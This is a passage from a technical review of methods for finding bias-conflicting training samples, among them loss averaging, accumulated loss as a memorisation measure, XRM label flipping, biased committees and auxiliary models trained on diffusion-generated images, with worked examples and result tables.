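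The ranking is now right, but the green zero's average of 0.50 is well below Zhao and colleagues' cut-off of 0.8. Suppose an exception scores 0.95 until the model memorises it and 0.02 afterwards. Its average reaches 0.8 only if memorisation comes after about 84% of training (epoch 168 of 200). A lower cut-off would catch more exceptions, but also more aligned images that the model learns slowly. For example, an untidy red zero scoring 0.80, 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 averages 0.36. It is better to keep the green zero's score high for longer, so Zhao and colleagues combine averaging with a more strongly biased model.

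### What each component adds

Zhao and colleagues measured the average precision of seven ways of scoring. The table adds a random ranking for comparison.

| Average precision (%) | Colored MNIST, ρ = 98% | Biased CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 2 | about 1 |
| Ordinary model | 27.0 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary model, early stopping | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 37.0 | 27.8 |
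| Generalised cross-entropy, averaged | 89.3 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary model, averaged | 53.8 | 46.5 |
| Confident-picking, averaged | 95.0 | 61.5 |
| Confident-picking with a peer model, averaged | 98.8 | 67.6 |

Without averaging, the ordinary model still does much better than chance, so memorisation doesn't completely erase the signal. Averaging its scores over training doubles average precision on the digits and more than triples it on the faces, without changing how the model trains.

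Early stopping does slightly better than averaging alone on Biased CelebA, by 1.4 points. The comparison doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so the gap may be chance, but it does show that one well-chosen checkpoint can be as good as the average of 100. Averaging is more practical because it avoids having to find that checkpoint, which people can't do by measuring average precision if they don't have bias labels.

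On the digits, combining averaging with the special loss gives a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The loss alone adds 10.0 points to the ordinary model's 27.0%, averaging alone adds 26.8, and the two together add 62.3. This is consistent with the loss only delaying memorisation, since the exceptions' scores then stay high for longer, which raises their average. On the faces, the loss alone adds 14.5 points, averaging alone adds 33.2, and the two together add 38.8, so their gains partly overlap.

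The methods can rank differently at a strict cut-off. When Zhao and colleagues set the cut-offs to give a precision of about 98.5% on the digits, the averaged ordinary model found 5.5% of the exceptions. The special loss without averaging found 23.4%, although its average precision was much lower. One explanation is that the special loss leaves some exceptions unlearnt at the end of training, so they stay at the top of the list while the memorised ones fall far down it. Averaging an ordinary model's scores would instead move most exceptions part of the way up, where they mix with the harder aligned images.

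Both rows with confident-picking also use averaging, so the table can't show how much averaging matters once the model has stopped training on most of the exceptions. If the exceptions' scores stayed near 1 throughout, the last checkpoint might rank them almost as well as the average does. Averaging would still protect against late memorisation. In the example above, an exception that the model memorises at epoch 180 of 200 keeps an average score of 0.86.

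### Accumulated loss and the memorisation score

Research on memorisation arrived at nearly the same quantity for a different purpose. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, wanted a cheap substitute for Feldman's memorisation score, which compares networks trained with and without a sample. They add up a sample's loss over all T training steps and call the total the cumulative sample loss:

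CSL(z) = Σ_t ℓ(w_t, z), for t = 0, …, T − 1

Here z is a labelled sample, w_t are the network weights at step t, and ℓ is normally the cross-entropy. Over the five checkpoints above, the sum is 0.51 for the red zero and 5.93 for the green one. The ratio is almost 12, compared with less than 6 for the averaged scores, because the loss, unlike the score, has no upper limit. The accumulated loss is never smaller than the accumulated score, since −log p is always at least 1 − p.

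Their main theorem is about averages over a group of samples and over the randomness of training. If the loss always lies between 0 and L, then

E[mem(z)] ≤ (E[CSL(z)] + β − ξ) / L ≤ 1 + β/L

The theorem has three further conditions:

- The gradient of the loss changes smoothly with the weights, so that a small change in the weights causes at most a proportionally small change in the gradient.
- The gradient from a random batch is correct on average, and its variance is bounded.
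- Removing any one sample from the training set changes the loss on any sample by at most β, a property called uniform stability.

The offset ξ brings the accumulated loss into the right range. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so for that loss the paper proves a version with L = 1 and without the final upper bound.

The proof uses a sample's learning time, which is the first step at which the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input picture, averaged over all steps so far, falls below a set threshold. Ravikumar and colleagues show that average learning time, multiplied by a constant, limits average memorisation (up to the stability term β/L), and that accumulated loss limits average learning time. Samples that the network learns early can therefore be only weakly memorised on average.

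The offset ξ makes the theorem weaker than it looks. In the proof, ξ is the expected sum of the same losses one step later, from w_1 to w_T. Subtracting it from the accumulated loss leaves only the first loss minus the last, so the bound doesn't depend on the losses in between. To compare groups, Ravikumar and colleagues replace each group's offset with the smallest one. The bound then rises with accumulated loss, but it is looser and can exceed 1, the highest possible memorisation score.

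Under the inequality, a low accumulated loss implies little memorisation, but a high loss can occur with little memorisation too. If confident-picking keeps a green zero out of every update, for example, the model never memorises it, and the loss on that image stays high throughout training. The high loss would wrongly suggest memorisation, though it is ideal for finding bias conflicts. The theorem also concerns the loss that training minimises, so it doesn't directly cover the averaged score of a model trained with cross-entropy.

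The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Ravikumar and colleagues compared several measures that take little compute with the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang had published for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, by Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, introduced one of these measures, which is how sharply the loss curves around each training image, averaged over the epochs.

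| Correlation with the memorisation score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Averaged curvature | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Number of times forgotten | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Accumulated loss | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The first and last rows compare the loss at the final checkpoint with the loss accumulated over the whole of training. On CIFAR-100, the final loss correlates only weakly with memorisation, while the accumulated loss correlates strongly. The gain is smaller on ImageNet, perhaps because the network had not fitted all of that dataset by the end of training. Among the most memorised samples, the correlation for accumulated loss falls to 0.40 on CIFAR-100 and 0.21 on ImageNet, so it is better at separating memorised samples from the rest than at ranking them by how strongly they were memorised.

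Two ImageNet images of peacocks show why the loss trajectory retains this information. The network's loss on the easy image drops quickly and stays low, while its loss on the hard one stays high for much longer before dropping. Memorisation makes the final losses similar but can't change the earlier ones. In a biased dataset, an average over the whole of training always includes the early window to which Fazla and Hashemi's theorem applies.

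Fazla and Hashemi argue that the shortcut dominates accumulated loss throughout training. This is a stronger claim than their theorem proves, but averaging doesn't depend on it. If the two kinds of sample have equal scores after the window, the early difference still determines which kind has the higher average.

Their own method also pairs accumulated loss with a more biased model. After each epoch, it gives every sample a new training weight of exp(−ℓ/m), where ℓ is the sample's loss and m is the median loss. A sample with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median gets 0.007. Because the weight depends on the ratio of loss to median, it still suppresses exceptions after the model has fitted the aligned samples, which is when generalised cross-entropy becomes ineffective. With a median of 0.01, an exception with a loss of 3 gets a weight of almost zero. But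 an exception the model has already memorised gets a high weight, just as it would pass the test in confident-picking.

### Using the shape of the trajectory

An average does not depend on the order of the checkpoints, so a sample that the model learns and then forgets can have the same average score as one it learns late. Several methods are designed to use the order too.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Debiased Representations via Conditional Attribute Interpolation* (2023), follow two probabilities for each sample. One is for the labelled class. The other is for what they call the bias class, the wrong class that most often has the highest probability among the wrong classes over the epochs. For a typical aligned sample, the probability of the labelled class is high almost from the start and the other stays low. For a bias-conflicting sample, the bias class leads at first, and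 the curves cross as the model learns the label. The crossing resembles the Greek letter χ, so the method is called the χ-pattern. Its score is

s = Σ_t [e^(−A₁t) · ℓ_y(t) + e^(A₂t) · ℓ_b(t)]

where ℓ_y(t) and ℓ_b(t) are the losses at epoch t if the correct answer were the labelled class or the bias class, and A₁ and A₂ are settings. The first term gives most weight to early losses on the labelled class. Later epochs add less and less to it, so it hardly depends on how long training runs. The second term rewards a high loss on the bias class late in training. It is harder to see how this term separates the two kinds of sample, because a well-fitted aligned sample also has a high loss for every wrong class.

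Zhang and colleagues compared the score with others on Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, where 300 images are bias-conflicting. In a perfect ranking, the top 294 images would include 98% of them.

| Score | Average precision (%) | Images needed to include 98% of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the margin | 89.2 | 686 |
| Zhao and colleagues, early version | 96.0 | 451 |
| Loss, following Nam and colleagues | 98.2 | 418 |
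| χ-pattern | 98.4 | 372 |

Pleiss and colleagues introduced the area under the margin in 2020 to find wrong labels. It is the average over training of the gap between the labelled class's logit and the largest other logit. The χ-pattern does best, but its average precision is only 0.2 points higher than that of the loss, so the shape of the curve adds little on this dataset.

The high figure for the loss also seems to conflict with the 37.0% that Zhao and colleagues report for generalised cross-entropy without averaging. The two groups used different networks and different shares of aligned samples, and a loss taken at a good point in training can rank samples far better than one taken at the end. Results for the same method in different papers are therefore a poor guide to which score is best.

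Forgetting counts, which Toneva and colleagues proposed in 2019, are an older way to use the order. A forgetting event occurs when a network misclassifies a training sample that it classified correctly at an earlier check. Mislabelled and difficult samples tend to switch between being classified correctly and incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues list a 2021 method that used forgettable samples to find bias-conflicting ones.

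The count ignores how long a sample stayed wrong before the network first got it right. In the five-checkpoint example, the red zero is correct from the start, while the green zero becomes correct later and stays correct. Both have a count of zero, but their average scores are 0.09 and 0.50. A threshold also means that a small fluctuation in probability can switch a sample between correct and incorrect, which is why Ravikumar and colleagues prefer a sum. In their comparison, the count correlated moderately with memorisation on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on ImageNet.

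*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) tries to predict which samples an attacker could identify as part of the training data. It scores each sample by the spread of its losses over training instead of their sum, measuring spread as the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Of the 1% of CIFAR-10 samples with the largest spread, 61% were vulnerable to a strong attack that requires training many additional models.

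In the five-checkpoint example, the interquartile range of the loss is about 0.1 for the red zero and 1.8 for the green one, so it separates them well. But if the green zero's loss stayed at 3 throughout, its interquartile range would be zero. The measure detects samples that the model learns partway through training, so it is unsuitable for a strongly biased auxiliary model that never learns the exceptions.

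### Cost and the length of training

Averaging takes little extra compute. If a forward pass through the network takes one unit of compute per sample, the backward pass takes about two, so training takes about three units per sample in each epoch. Training already computes each sample's loss, so adding these losses up takes almost no extra compute. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm instead runs the whole training set through the current model after every epoch, which adds one unit, or a third. With two auxiliary models the total is eight units, about 2.7 times the compute needed to train one ordinary model. Neither version needs to keep old checkpoints, because a running total for each sample is enough.

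Averaged curvature takes more compute. Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that it takes between 3.7 and 14.3 times as much as a single training run, depending on how precisely one measures the curvature.

Averaging removes the need to choose a checkpoint, but someone still has to decide how long to train. If the run in the five-checkpoint example continued for 15 more checkpoints, with scores of 0.01 for the red zero and 0.02 for the green one, their averages would fall from 0.09 to 0.03 and from 0.50 to 0.14. The green zero would still score higher, but a fixed cut-off between 0.14 and 0.50 would no longer separate the two.

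Longer training can also harm the ranking. Suppose the two kinds of sample have different scores only early in training, and each checkpoint adds independent random variation of the same size. When K doubles, the difference between the averages halves, but the random variation in each average shrinks only by a factor of √2, so the difference becomes harder to detect. The effect should be milder in practice, since scores vary less once most of them are close to zero. Zhao and colleagues compare the components at only one training length per dataset, so their results don't show how large the effect is.

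A model that never learns the exceptions avoids most of this problem, because their scores stay near 1 however long the average runs. When memorisation takes just a few epochs, as Ciranni and colleagues observed for some auxiliary models, only a few per cent of a 100-epoch average is useful. Scoring every tenth epoch to save time would then miss most of the signal.

Two recent methods stop training early without a validation set. In one of them, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (2026), Ravikumar and colleagues accumulate the gradient of the loss with respect to each input picture. These gradients grow, peak and shrink during training, and the overall size of the network's weights peaks at about the same time, so they stop training at that point. Their measure still correlates highly with the memorisation score and is about ten times faster to compute than accumulated loss.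 Much of the information about memorisation in the training trajectory must therefore be available well before the end of a normal run.

*Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) uses a single checkpoint, taken when the median training loss has fallen by about 95%, and checks whether the model's internal representation of each sample fits its label. This timing rule might suit biased datasets too. With 98% of the samples bias-aligned, the median loss is the loss of an aligned sample, so it would drop once the model had learnt the shortcut, whether or not the model had begun to memorise the exceptions.

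## Can each sample be scored by a model that never saw it?

Most of the methods so far score samples with a model that may have trained on them, and try to limit how much it memorises. A held-out prediction comes from a model that never trained on the sample being scored. That model can't have memorised the details peculiar to one green zero, so those details can't lower that image's score, however large the network is or however long it trains.

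Near-duplicates weaken this guarantee. CelebA has many photographs of the same celebrities, so a network that has memorised one picture of a blond man may recognise him in another it never trained on.

### Why splitting the data is not enough

The obvious method is to split the training set into two random halves, train an ordinary network on each, and score every sample with the network that did not train on it. Pezeshki and colleagues explain that many exceptions would then get low scores and be grouped with the bias-aligned samples. An ordinary network classifies about 62% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly at test time, so it would also get roughly half of the held-out exceptions right.

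The test accuracies of You and colleagues' ResNet-50 support a similar conclusion. At those accuracies, a list of the model's mistakes on held-out samples would still miss about 98 of the 240 bias-conflicting Waterbirds images. An auxiliary model therefore has to rely on the shortcut more than an ordinarily trained model does, even when it scores only held-out samples.

### XRM: two halves and flipped labels

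Pezeshki and colleagues strengthen the bias by changing the training labels. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), assigns each training sample at random to one of two networks, A and B, and then repeats three steps:

1. Each network takes a training step on its own half, using a cross-entropy loss that gives every class equal weight.
2. Each network predicts the other half. For each sample, let k be the class that the held-out network prefers and p the probability it gives to k.
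3. With probability (p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1), where n is the number of classes, k replaces the sample's current label.

Suppose a landbird on water belongs to A's half, and B gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. With two classes, the flip probability is (0.9 − 0.5) · 2/1 = 0.8. It is zero at p = 0.5, so an untrained network causes almost no flips. If B prefers the label the sample already has, the replacement changes nothing.

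After the flip, A trains on an image of a landbird in front of a lake, labelled "waterbird". The label now matches the background, so A relies more on the background. Its predictions for B's half then become more biased, which flips more labels there. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". In the ideal case, the labels end up describing the backgrounds, and both networks misclassify every exception when judged by the original labels.

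The published code makes a new draw at every training step, and a flipped label stays flipped until a later draw changes it. At confidence p = 0.9, the original label survives one draw with probability 0.2 and three draws with probability 0.008. Even at p = 0.6, where each draw flips the label with probability 0.2, it survives 20 draws only about 1% of the time. If the model keeps making the same mistake, its confidence therefore mostly determines how soon the label flips, and matters less for whether it flips at all.

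After training, a "cross-mistake" rule divides the data:

e(x, y) = 1 if A or B misclassifies x, and 0 otherwise

Here y is the original label. The short code listing in the paper overwrites the training labels during the loop and then applies the rule to the overwritten labels, which would hide most of the mistakes. A reimplementation should keep a copy of the originals. One of the two networks never trained on the sample, and a mistake by that network is enough to flag the sample, even if the other network has memorised it. Validation samples are new to both networks, so the rule labels them too. In a two-class task, combining e with the class label gives four groups, which GroupDRO or another group-based method can then use to train the final classifier.

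Peer-picking also uses two networks, but both train on the same samples, and disagreement between them is a sign of memorisation. In XRM, the two networks grow more alike. On Waterbirds, their predictions were nearly the same by the end, and almost all the flipped labels belonged to the two smallest groups, which are the bias-conflicting ones. CrossSplit, the method most similar to XRM, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data and changes labels, but it does so to repair wrong labels, whereas XRM deliberately corrupts correct ones.

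XRM takes about as long as training one ordinary network. On the same kind of graphics card, a run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes with XRM and 20 hours with Learning to Split, an earlier method that searches for the hardest possible split of the data.

For most of the image datasets, the two networks were last layers on top of a frozen ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. This avoids the failure Feldman and Zhang found when they held samples out of the last layer only, because their deeper layers had already trained on those samples and labels. But training only a last layer also limits memorisation by leaving few weights to train. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, so on CelebA each network had about 4,100 weights to fit some 81,000 images. The CelebA result therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from holding samples out. Pezeshki and colleagues state that XRM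 needs both held-out samples and label flipping, but give no figures for versions without them.

### How good are the groups?

The next table compares GroupDRO with three sources of groups. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Worst-group accuracy with GroupDRO (%) | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
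| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |

On the first five datasets, XRM's groups are nearly as good as the human ones or slightly better. On Waterbirds, they beat the human groups in Pezeshki and colleagues' own GroupDRO experiments, but that human-group result is about five points below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with the true groups.

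The large gap on ColorMNIST has a different explanation. This version of the dataset has two classes and two colours, and the human annotations record only which of two collections a sample came from. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of one collection and 90% of the other, but for only 10% of the test set. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time throughout. A rule based on colour is therefore at least 80% accurate in every human-defined group, better than a rule based on shape, so GroupDRO favours it. XRM instead separates the samples whose colour disagrees with the label, and its 69.7% is close to the 75% ceiling for shape. The 10.1% comes from using the human annotations and is not what GroupDRO would achieve with true bias labels.

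The Dominoes datasets provide a fairer test at a high aligned share. Each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. The task is to classify the photograph, and the digit matches the class in 99% of the training data. With photographs of clothing, worst-group accuracy was 50.7% after ordinary training, 86.7% with XRM's groups and 85.3% with the true groups. With cars and trucks, the three figures were 48.3%, 68.8% and 69.4%.

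The groups look worse when the final stage uses subsampling, which discards samples from the larger groups until all groups are equal in size. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 44.6% with XRM's groups, compared with 71.1% for human groups and 65.4% for class labels alone. One possible reason is that XRM produced a very small group, so that subsampling threw away most of the data, but the paper doesn't investigate this. On Waterbirds, subsampling reached 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with human ones, even though GroupDRO did slightly better with XRM's. A good GroupDRO result is therefore weak evidence that the inferred groups match the true ones. (Human groups can fail too. On MultiNLI, subsampling with them gave 52.4%, with a standard deviation of 25.8 points, against 72.0% with XRM's.)

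The inferred groups can be useful even when they don't match human categories. PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles, such as photographs and sketches, and models are tested on a style missing from their training data. When photographs were the missing style, XRM put every dog in one group, regardless of style. Accuracy on photographs was still 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for human-defined groups. With each style missing in turn, the lowest of the four accuracies was 77.3% for XRM's groups, 77.7% for human-defined groups and 71.6% for random ones.

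XRM can also do harm, because it assumes that whatever is easiest to learn is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues built two datasets in which, across the pooled training data, the label agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time and with its colour 85% of the time. The pooled data are statistically identical in the two datasets, so they can't reveal which feature will stay reliable at test time. XRM raises accuracy from 37% to 71% when that feature is shape, but lowers it from 85% to 57% when it is colour.

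### Shifting the logits instead of forming groups

The cross-mistake rule records only whether each held-out prediction is right or wrong. Memorisation-aware training, by Bayat and colleagues, instead uses the held-out probabilities to change the final classifier's loss on each sample. They compute these probabilities by dividing a trained XRM model's logits by a temperature τ between 0.001 and 0.1, then applying the softmax. A smaller τ pushes each probability closer to 0 or 1.

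The method then calibrates the probabilities. If k is the class that the held-out model predicts, the training data show how often each true label y goes with each prediction k. Averaging over the predictions gives

p̄(y | x) = Σ_k p(y | k) · p_held-out(k | x)

During training, the final classifier's logits f(x) are replaced in the loss by

f(x) + log p̄(· | x)

At test time the classifier uses f(x) alone. Like the product of experts that Sanh and colleagues used, the method adds a biased model's output to the main model's logits, but its biased predictions are held out and calibrated.

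Suppose the held-out model for Waterbirds looks only at the background and is always certain. It predicts "landbird" for the 3,554 training images with a land background and is right for 3,498 of them (98.4%). It predicts "waterbird" for the 1,241 images with a water background and is right for 1,057 of them (85.2%). The table gives the result when the final classifier has not yet learnt anything and its own logits are equal.

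| Group | Held-out prediction | p̄ for the labelled class | Pull on the final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Landbird | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| Landbird on water | Waterbird | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| Waterbird on land | Landbird | 0.016 | 0.984 |
| Waterbird on water | Waterbird | 0.852 | 0.148 |

The gradient from a landbird on water is 54 times as large as the gradient from a landbird on land. The final classifier can reduce the loss on the landbird on water only by raising its own logit for "landbird". For a landbird on land, the shift already puts nearly all the probability on "landbird", so the classifier gains little by learning the background.

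The example also shows why calibration matters. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 2 between the held-out model's logits becomes a difference of 200. Without calibration, every confident held-out mistake would shift the logits by that amount and make the loss on the sample very large. With calibration, the largest shift in the example is log(3,498/56), or 4.1.

Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting logits is more robust than reweighting samples. In a small logistic regression with 100 points, reweighting changed the path of training but not the classifier it eventually reached, whereas a shift changed both. But that shift grew in proportion to the length of the weight vector, while the shift in their actual method is fixed for each sample. A fixed shift loses its advantage in long training. Once a sample's margin m is large, its logistic loss is about e^(−m), and adding a constant c to the margin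 multiplies this loss by e^(−c), which is the same as reweighting the sample. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the method as used, which also stops training early.

The results without any human group labels, even for validation, are as follows.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | XRM with GroupDRO | Memorisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
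| CelebA | 54.3 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.1 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 72.2 | 68.1 |

The small leads on CelebA and MultiNLI are within the variation between runs. On MultiNLI the method keeps average accuracy higher, at 79.6% compared with 75.8%. On CivilComments it trails XRM by about four points and barely improves on ordinary training. It reached 74.0% there when Bayat and colleagues used human group labels to choose the settings and the stopping point. So the shift seems to work on CivilComments, and the loss seems to come from using inferred groups to choose the model.

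### A committee trained on small samples

With more than two models, each can train on a much smaller part of the data. In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues train 40 small classifiers for CelebA, each on its own random sample of 300 images. The training set has 162,770 images, so about 93% of them appear in none of the samples. A typical sample contains two or three blond men, too few to teach a classifier much about them.

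The members vote on every training image. If c is the share of members that classify the image correctly, its weight in training the final classifier is

w = 1/(c + α), with α = 0.02

| Members correct, out of 40 | Weight |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 50 |

The share of members that are wrong, 1 − c, is a bias-conflict score averaged over 40 models, with each model's score rounded to 0 or 1. Going from no correct members to one out of 40 cuts the weight by more than half, so a single member that has memorised an exception makes a large difference. Such memorisation can affect only the roughly 7% of images that some member trained on.

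After a warm-up of a few epochs, each committee member also trains to match the final classifier's predictions on images outside its own sample, a technique called knowledge distillation, so those images are no longer strictly held out. This is meant to lower the weight of exceptions that the final classifier already gets right, so that training can concentrate on harder ones. But the final classifier trains on every image. If it memorises an exception, the committee can learn the right answer from its predictions, and the exception's weight falls even though the classifier has learnt nothing general. Kim and colleagues don't test for this, but their results suggest that the benefits of distillation outweigh it.

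In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, all committee members share a frozen feature extractor, trained on the target images without labels. The paper's supplement includes a detailed comparison on CelebA that separates the parts of the method.

| Committee | Each member's training data | Distillation | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | No | 38.5 ± 4.1 |
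| 1 member | All images | No | 64.1 ± 2.4 |
| 1 member | Random sample | No | 72.7 ± 11.7 |
| 1 member | Random sample | Yes | 77.9 ± 3.1 |
| 40 members | All images | No | 78.0 ± 4.3 |
| 40 members | Random samples | No | 81.3 ± 2.3 |
| 40 members | Random samples | Yes | 85.5 ± 1.4 |

The number of members matters most. Going from 1 to 40 members that all train on everything adds 13.9 points. Giving the 40 members separate samples adds another 3.3, which is less than the variation between runs. For a single member, training on a random sample adds 8.6 points on average, but the result then depends heavily on which images are in it. These figures are decent evidence for using many models and weaker evidence for holding samples out. They also come from settings tuned on bias-conflicting validation images, so the method as tested on CelebA used bias labels.

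A comparison of feature extractors fits Feldman and Zhang's warning about deeper layers. The 40-member committee without distillation reached 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 27 points, when it used features trained on CelebA's hair-colour labels. It reached 68.9% with features pre-trained on ImageNet and 81.3% with features trained on CelebA without labels. The first extractor had already been trained on the label of every image that the members held out. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer, less biased features that come from training without labels, and the two explanations could both be true.

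Adding more models doesn't help much if they all learn the real task. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee et al., 2022) reports that replacing the filter in its BiasEnsemble method with five biased models trained on all the data worked less well, because each model gradually learnt the intended attribute from the exceptions.

### Training only on generated images

The two halves in XRM and the samples in the committee still contain exceptions. Diffusing DeBias (Ciranni et al.) avoids this by training the auxiliary model only on generated pictures. Its generator is a class-conditional diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture of a requested class by removing the noise in many small steps.

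The diffusion model trains on the biased dataset at 64 × 64 pixels and generates 1,000 pictures per class. A DenseNet-121, another common image network, then trains on those pictures and scores the real ones. The scores can be used to form groups for GroupDRO or to compute Nam and colleagues' relative difficulty weight, with the frozen DenseNet-121 replacing the auxiliary model trained with the special loss.

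For the groups, a real image counts as bias-conflicting if the auxiliary model misclassifies it and its loss satisfies

loss > μ + γσ, with γ = 3

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the auxiliary model's loss over the real training set. If μ were 0.3 and σ 0.8, the threshold would be 2.7, and an image would pass only if its labelled class had a probability below 0.067. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + γ²) of any set of numbers can lie that far above the mean. The filter can therefore never flag more than 10% of the training set. That is enough for the benchmarks here, but in a dataset with 15% exceptions it would miss at least a third of them.

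| Method | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | BFFHQ, bias-conflicting test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 63.0 |
| Generated images, relative difficulty weight | 91.56 | 70.9 |
| Generated images, GroupDRO with filter | 90.8 | 74.7 |
| Generated images, GroupDRO without filter | 90.3 | 71.4 |

BFFHQ consists of 19,200 face photographs labelled "young" or "old", in which 99.5% of the young people are women and 99.5% of the old people are men. The filter helps more on BFFHQ than on Waterbirds, as expected when exceptions are so rare that ordinary errors easily outnumber them. The methods in the first two rows use the same weighting formula, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the auxiliary model. But Ciranni and colleagues took the figures for Learning from Failure from earlier papers, whose other settings may differ.

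The 91.56% on Waterbirds is slightly above the 91.4% for GroupDRO with true group labels, but it is the best result from the nine settings tested. The number of generated images has a moderate effect.

| Generated images in total | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO with filter (%) | 86.3 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| Relative difficulty weight (%) | 84.4 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 91.6 |

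The main text describes the last column as 2,000 images per class, while the appendix says 2,000 in total. The appendix must be right, because the main experiments used 1,000 per class and their results match that column. So 100 generated images of each bird type are enough for the second method to reach 90%.

The drawback is that the diffusion model takes a long time to train, about 14 hours on BFFHQ, which Ciranni and colleagues describe as their largest dataset. Generation quality may also fall when the dataset is very small.

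### What does 89% identification accuracy mean?

Ciranni and colleagues also report that the auxiliary model's mistakes distinguish bias-aligned from bias-conflicting samples with an accuracy of 89% on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ, which they call very high. They don't say whether these are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracies on the two kinds of sample. If they are plain accuracies, the method does worse than labelling every sample bias-aligned, which would score 95% and 99.5%.

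A plain accuracy would imply about 527 errors on Waterbirds, which is 11% of its 4,795 images. Even if the model found all 240 exceptions, it would also wrongly flag 527 bias-aligned images, so its precision would be 31%. On BFFHQ, which has only 96 exceptions, 768 errors would mean a precision of at most 11%.

If the 89% for Waterbirds is a balanced accuracy, the precision depends on the accuracy for each kind of image. An accuracy of 89% on both the aligned and the bias-conflicting images would again give a precision of about 30%, but 99% on the aligned images and 79% on the bias-conflicting ones would give about 80%. The wording could also mean that 89% of the misclassified images were bias-conflicting. Because of this ambiguity, the identification figures can't be compared with the precision of other methods, and the final classifier's accuracy is better evidence for this method.

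Low precision would not be surprising, because the auxiliary model learns from generated 64 × 64 pictures but has to classify real photographs. It may misclassify some aligned images only because they look different from its training data.

### Does the generator leave out the exceptions?

The method works best if the diffusion model produces almost no exceptions. Ciranni and colleagues asked two annotators to check each generated picture for the bias, and counted words in automatic captions. Words for land and water were common in the Waterbirds captions, which confirms that the backgrounds appear but doesn't show how often they match the bird. The paper doesn't report how many exceptions the model generated.

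The share of aligned pictures depends partly on the settings used to generate them. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Diffusing DeBias, varied these settings without retraining the diffusion models. One setting, guidance strength, controls how strongly the requested class shapes the picture. On BFFHQ and a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds, strong guidance made the generated pictures more biased than the training data, while weak guidance with few steps made them less biased. In portraits of lawyers from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, the share showing the stereotypical gender rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Using fewer steps to save time could therefore produce more exceptions.

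But more biased pictures don't always help. On Waterbirds, Ciranni and colleagues got their best results at a guidance strength of 1, and worst-group accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower at higher strengths. Strong guidance also makes the pictures less varied, which may explain the drop.

A few generated exceptions would do limited harm. If the diffusion model reproduced the proportions in Waterbirds, about 100 of its 2,000 pictures would be bias-conflicting. The auxiliary model could memorise these pictures, but because they are new, memorising their details would not lower the scores of the real exceptions. Those scores would fall only if the diffusion model copied real exceptions from its training set.

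### Can the diffusion model memorise them?

Diffusion models copy training images if they train for long enough. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that the training time needed to produce good pictures doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, while memorisation starts later, after a time that grows linearly with dataset size. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports the same linear growth, and that larger models start memorising earlier. So for a given network and batch size, the number of passes through the data is a rough guide to the risk of memorisation. Ciranni and colleagues' training settings imply the following.

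| Dataset | Training images | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| BAR (photographs of six actions) | 1,941 | 1,154 |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 1,001 |
| BFFHQ | 19,200 | 333 |
| ImageNet-9 (nine broad classes) | 57,200 | 56 |

With as many as a thousand passes, copying is a realistic concern for the two smallest datasets, although it is unknown when this network starts copying.

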